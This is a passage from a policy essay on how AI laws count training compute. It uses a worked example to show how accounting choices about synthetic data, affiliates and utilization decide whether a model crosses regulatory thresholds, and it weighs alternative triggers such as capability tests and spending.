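| Both, plus synthetic data | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| All four | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold only if all four parts count, because even the smallest is twice the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold. Each omission is also defensible. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the state laws do not mention synthetic data, and California's compute test does not mention affiliates.

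The developer would probably stay outside SB 53. The listed stages total 8 × 10^25, or 9 × 10^25 if the affiliate's work counts as a later modification by the same developer. New York's definition of people acting in concert makes it easier to include the affiliate, but the total would still be 9 × 10^25. The model would cross the threshold in either state only if that state treated data generation as part of the original training run.

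None of this would matter in the EU, because every row is far above 10^25 FLOP. If each part used a tenth of the compute, however, the EU result would depend just as much on the accounting. The compute used for the private data counts, which brings the developer's total to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the affiliate works on the developer's behalf, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. If the affiliate works on its own account, it has used far less than a third of the original training compute, and neither company has to notify the Commission.

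A good rule has to specify how to measure compute as well as what to count, because even a complete count depends on an estimate of chip utilization. If the developer's chips achieved 40% utilization during pre-training but the developer used 35% in its calculation, the pre-training figure would fall to 5.25 × 10^25 and the total to 9.75 × 10^25.

### Rules that would settle the case

The location-based figure has been the best safeguard in Scope 2 reporting, because companies can't change it by buying certificates. The equivalent for compute is a gross total, with no discounts or exclusions, reported beside any adjusted total. This developer would report 1.05 × 10^26 gross and perhaps 8 × 10^25 under the law's definition, and a regulator could see the difference. Calculating the gross total takes little work once the records exist. But publishing it would reveal something about a company's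 budget and methods, so developers might reasonably ask to file it confidentially.

A compute law that uses two figures should also state which one triggers its duties. The 2015 Scope 2 Guidance let companies choose which of two emissions figures to use for their climate targets, and that choice caused most of the trouble.

A gross total means little until the rule defines which computation it includes. Erben and colleagues propose counting computation by default and allowing exclusions only under set criteria. Under their proposal, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

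In reinforcement learning, generating the training data can take far more compute than updating the model's parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

In the worked case, this test would include everything except the synthetic data, for a total of 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate data that a developer could reuse for other models, because such data resembles data written by people and outsiders can't easily tell where it came from. They acknowledge that the AI Act's Recital 111 supports including this compute. Including it seems better for a rule meant to resist gaming, at least when the data is private, because the developer has the records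 and would otherwise have a reason to move work from training into data generation.

The rule must also cover discarded outputs. If the developer generated ten answers for each one it kept and counted only those it kept, its reported compute for synthetic data would fall to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and its reported total to 9.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

Any boundary on what compute counts will become outdated, and it will influence research in the meantime. For example, if a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the total is 10^26 if all ten count but 10^25 if only the largest does. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest in such cases, because combined models seldom gain capability in proportion to their compute, but they concede that developers could hide operations this way. Counting all ten would prevent this but discourage a useful technique. A general principle,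 with a list of examples that an agency can amend, would stay current longer than a fixed list in a statute.

Where a developer has no measurement, the rule should apply a default high enough to encourage measurement. For utilization, the default could be 60%, the top of the usual range for language models. If this developer hadn't measured its 40% utilization, its pre-training would count as 9 × 10^25 and its total as 1.35 × 10^26, so it would have a good reason to keep logs. However, the default would put some developers over the threshold when their actual compute was below it. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 for pre-training, also at 40% utilization, and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would see its total rise from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. Developers should therefore be able to replace a default with evidence at any time, and published totals should mark which figures are defaults.

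Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Mistakenly covering a few models is therefore easier to accept than it would be under a licensing law.

A rule also needs a default for conflicting estimates. Erben and colleagues would average the chip-based and architecture-based estimates, which differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in a sample of 23 models. But they recommend a geometric mean in the body of their study and a harmonic mean in the annex. If the two estimates are 9 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.004 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 9.98 × 10^25, so the choice of mean determines whether the model crosses a 10^26 threshold. Using the higher estimate unless the developer can explain the gap would avoid this problem, though it would penalize developers whose methods happen to disagree.

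Each operation should count once in a model's total, and one company should be responsible for the sum. In the worked case, that company would be the developer or its parent, which can require the affiliate to supply its figures. An independent company that modifies the model may be unable to get the original developer's figures, so it would need a default or a published total to start from.

Counting compute only once is harder when many models share a source. Suppose training a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer distills ten students from it, using another 3 × 10^25 for each. If the teacher's compute is divided equally among the students, each has a total of 5 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold, and making more students would lower every total further. If each student carries all the teacher's compute, each has 2.3 × 10^26, and even a small phone model is covered. Counting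 only the compute used to generate outputs for each student avoids this choice but misses most of the teacher's contribution. Capability tests would deal with strong students better than any way of dividing the teacher's compute.

**Reporting periods.** A cap on compute shares needs short reporting periods, for the reasons that led Dean and Larsen to propose two weeks. A threshold on cumulative compute needs prompt notice. If the affiliate's fine-tuning took this model over 10^26 in November, an annual report might not show it until the following spring, while a two-week notice rule would reveal it by mid-December. Erben and colleagues suggest one notice when a developer has allocated the chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. Three filings per model is a modest burden for a developer that trains one or two large models a year, but not for one that updates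 a model every month. Companies' resistance to hourly matching suggests that they would object to much more frequent reporting.

A rule that adds up affiliates' compute would settle the worked case without anyone having to prove that the affiliate did the fine-tuning to avoid the threshold. American law already has tools for treating related companies as one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) mention common control tests in banking and the integrated enterprise test in labor law. They also expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

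A ban on arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid the threshold would still help with cases nobody foresaw, such as two unrelated companies trading favors. But it would also create uncertainty, so honest developers would need legal advice on ordinary business decisions. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* predicts that anti-gaming rules work mainly by reducing harm and making conduct near the boundary less attractive. It claims less confidently that they reduce the search for loopholes.

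Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to stay just under the threshold by phasing in duties. If a developer files a short notice at half the threshold, and the most demanding duties begin well above it, crossing the threshold changes little, so the developer gains little by counting compute narrowly. The drawback is a more complicated law with more thresholds to argue over.

**Scheduled revision.** Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds twice a year and would raise the European one to 10^26, to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months needs room for about a twofold increase. They also consider setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. This rule would keep pace without legislation, but a leading company could move the threshold by choosing what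 to disclose.

Frequent revision makes planning harder because a training run can take two to six months. If new counting rules apply only to runs that start after a certain date, developers will hurry to start runs before that date, as companies might rush to sign electricity contracts before the new Scope 2 rules. After a revision, companies may also look for the new boundary, as *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* warns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that Governor Newsom requested, recommends that regulators be able to change the metric as well as the threshold.

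### Triggers other than compute

Even with better accounting, compute would not be the right trigger for every duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares triggers based on the developer, such as its number of employees, with triggers based on the cost of training, the properties of the model, or its impact, such as how many people use it. These triggers differ in how early the figure is known, how easily the developer can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing but less well on outside checks. The report warns that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

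| Trigger | Ways around it | The model in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | A narrow count | Covered only if all four parts count |
| Compute or a capability test | A narrow count together with weak testing | Also covered if it shows a dangerous ability |
| Compute and a capability test | Either a narrow count or weak testing | Covered only if it meets both conditions |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Dividing spending among companies | Covered if the developer spends enough, however it counts compute |
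| Training costs above $100 million | A narrow definition of cost | Not covered, at about $74 million in 2024 prices |

A capability test comes much closer than a compute threshold to measuring what lawmakers care about. If a law covers models that meet either test, leaving synthetic data out of the compute count doesn't help a developer whose model shows a dangerous ability. If a model must meet both, the developer can escape the law by falling short of either one. The AI Act is closer to the first approach, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on the basis of its capabilities or impact. In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal body to develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it as the technology changes.

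A developer can run most tests only after training, and results vary with how testers phrase their questions. A model can also underperform because of how it was trained or because the tester made little effort. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. This would be the harmful form of Goodhart's law, because the public would know less than if the law had not been passed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds are not substitutes, and that compute works best as an initial filter for deciding which models get closer scrutiny. Using compute this way mostly removes the reason not to look, because a developer above the compute threshold has to run the tests whatever it expects them to show.

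Company-level triggers avoid most disputes about what belongs to which model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company over that threshold would gain nothing by reclassifying synthetic data or calling an updated model new, though it could still shift spending between subsidiaries or argue about what counts as AI research. The trigger would also change less often than a compute threshold, because leading companies change more slowly than their models.

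The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss small companies with capable models. The California report warns against general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with influential models and noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees by ordinary business standards. Such measures could also cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the retailer problem by counting only AI spending, but it would miss a small company that reached dangerous capabilities with little spending. They concede that their approach would not be enough if such capabilities spread widely, and they also discuss combining it with a compute threshold. SB 53 already does something similar by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

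A trigger based on the cost of training a model is a weaker option. At about $7 million for each 10^25 FLOP, a $100 million threshold was equivalent to roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper a year, which would raise the equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^26 by 2026. The law's threshold in FLOP would have risen without anyone deciding to raise it. A cost trigger also has to specify whether to include expenses such as salaries and failed experiments, and a company that trains on its own chips can argue about what an hour on them costs.

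### Small firms and the wrong quantity

One argument for a simple count is that it is easier on small companies. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. Each addition to the count weakens both advantages. Counting more compute pushes models that were already close to the threshold over it, and their developers are often smaller than the companies far above it. If complete records cost $500,000 a year, that would be about 7% of the cost of a $7 million training run but less than 0.1% of the cost of a $700 million one.

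Erben and colleagues would reduce the burden by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of a model's compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because it is roughly the uncertainty that remains after averaging the two estimates. That is sensible for a threshold measured in powers of ten, but near the threshold it would let a developer report 10^26 FLOP for a model that used up to 1.25 × 10^26. In the worked case, synthetic data makes up about 14% of the total, so the developer could leave it out and report 9 × 10^25.

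Limiting the exemption to models away from the threshold would keep most of the benefit. If the omitted work is less than 20% of the total, a developer that counts less than 8 × 10^25 has a true total below 10^26. One that counts more than 10^26 is already over the threshold. Only developers between those figures would need the complete count. The developer in this example would have to add its synthetic data, bringing its total to 1.05 × 10^26. This approach still depends on developers being honest about the 20%, but it would spare most of them the complete count.

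Ball and Ramakrishnan have a more basic objection to strict accounting. They list questions that a complete definition would have to answer, such as how to count compute when a deployed model keeps learning from its users, and whether a small model counts if a covered model discovered the architecture that made it powerful. States could answer these differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another. Developers would try to stay just under each threshold, and regulators would respond by auditing their training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this effort would bring no matching gain in safety.

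Events since 2024 support part of this. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once predict a model's abilities from scarce resources they could track, because scale was the main source of progress. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP yet outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, much faster than pre-training compute. A plain sum weights both kinds equally, so it is becoming a poorer guide to ability as reasoning training grows.

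Weighting the operations would not solve this. If each reinforcement learning operation counted double, the developer in the worked case would reach 10^26 even without the synthetic data or the affiliate's fine-tuning. But researchers don't know the right weight, which probably varies with the model and the task, so companies and regulators would argue over it as they argue over emission factors.

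The objection is strongest against a law that bases all its duties on a single compute threshold. The model in the worked case has the same abilities whether its developer reports 8 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and a safety test would show more about its risks than the missing 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But somebody has to decide which models to test, ideally before training ends, and compute is one of the few figures available by then. For that purpose, the gross total, a fixed boundary and the rule on affiliates are worth the modest effort they require. Allocating a shared teacher's compute in detail, or weighting different kinds of training, would probably take more effort than it is worth.
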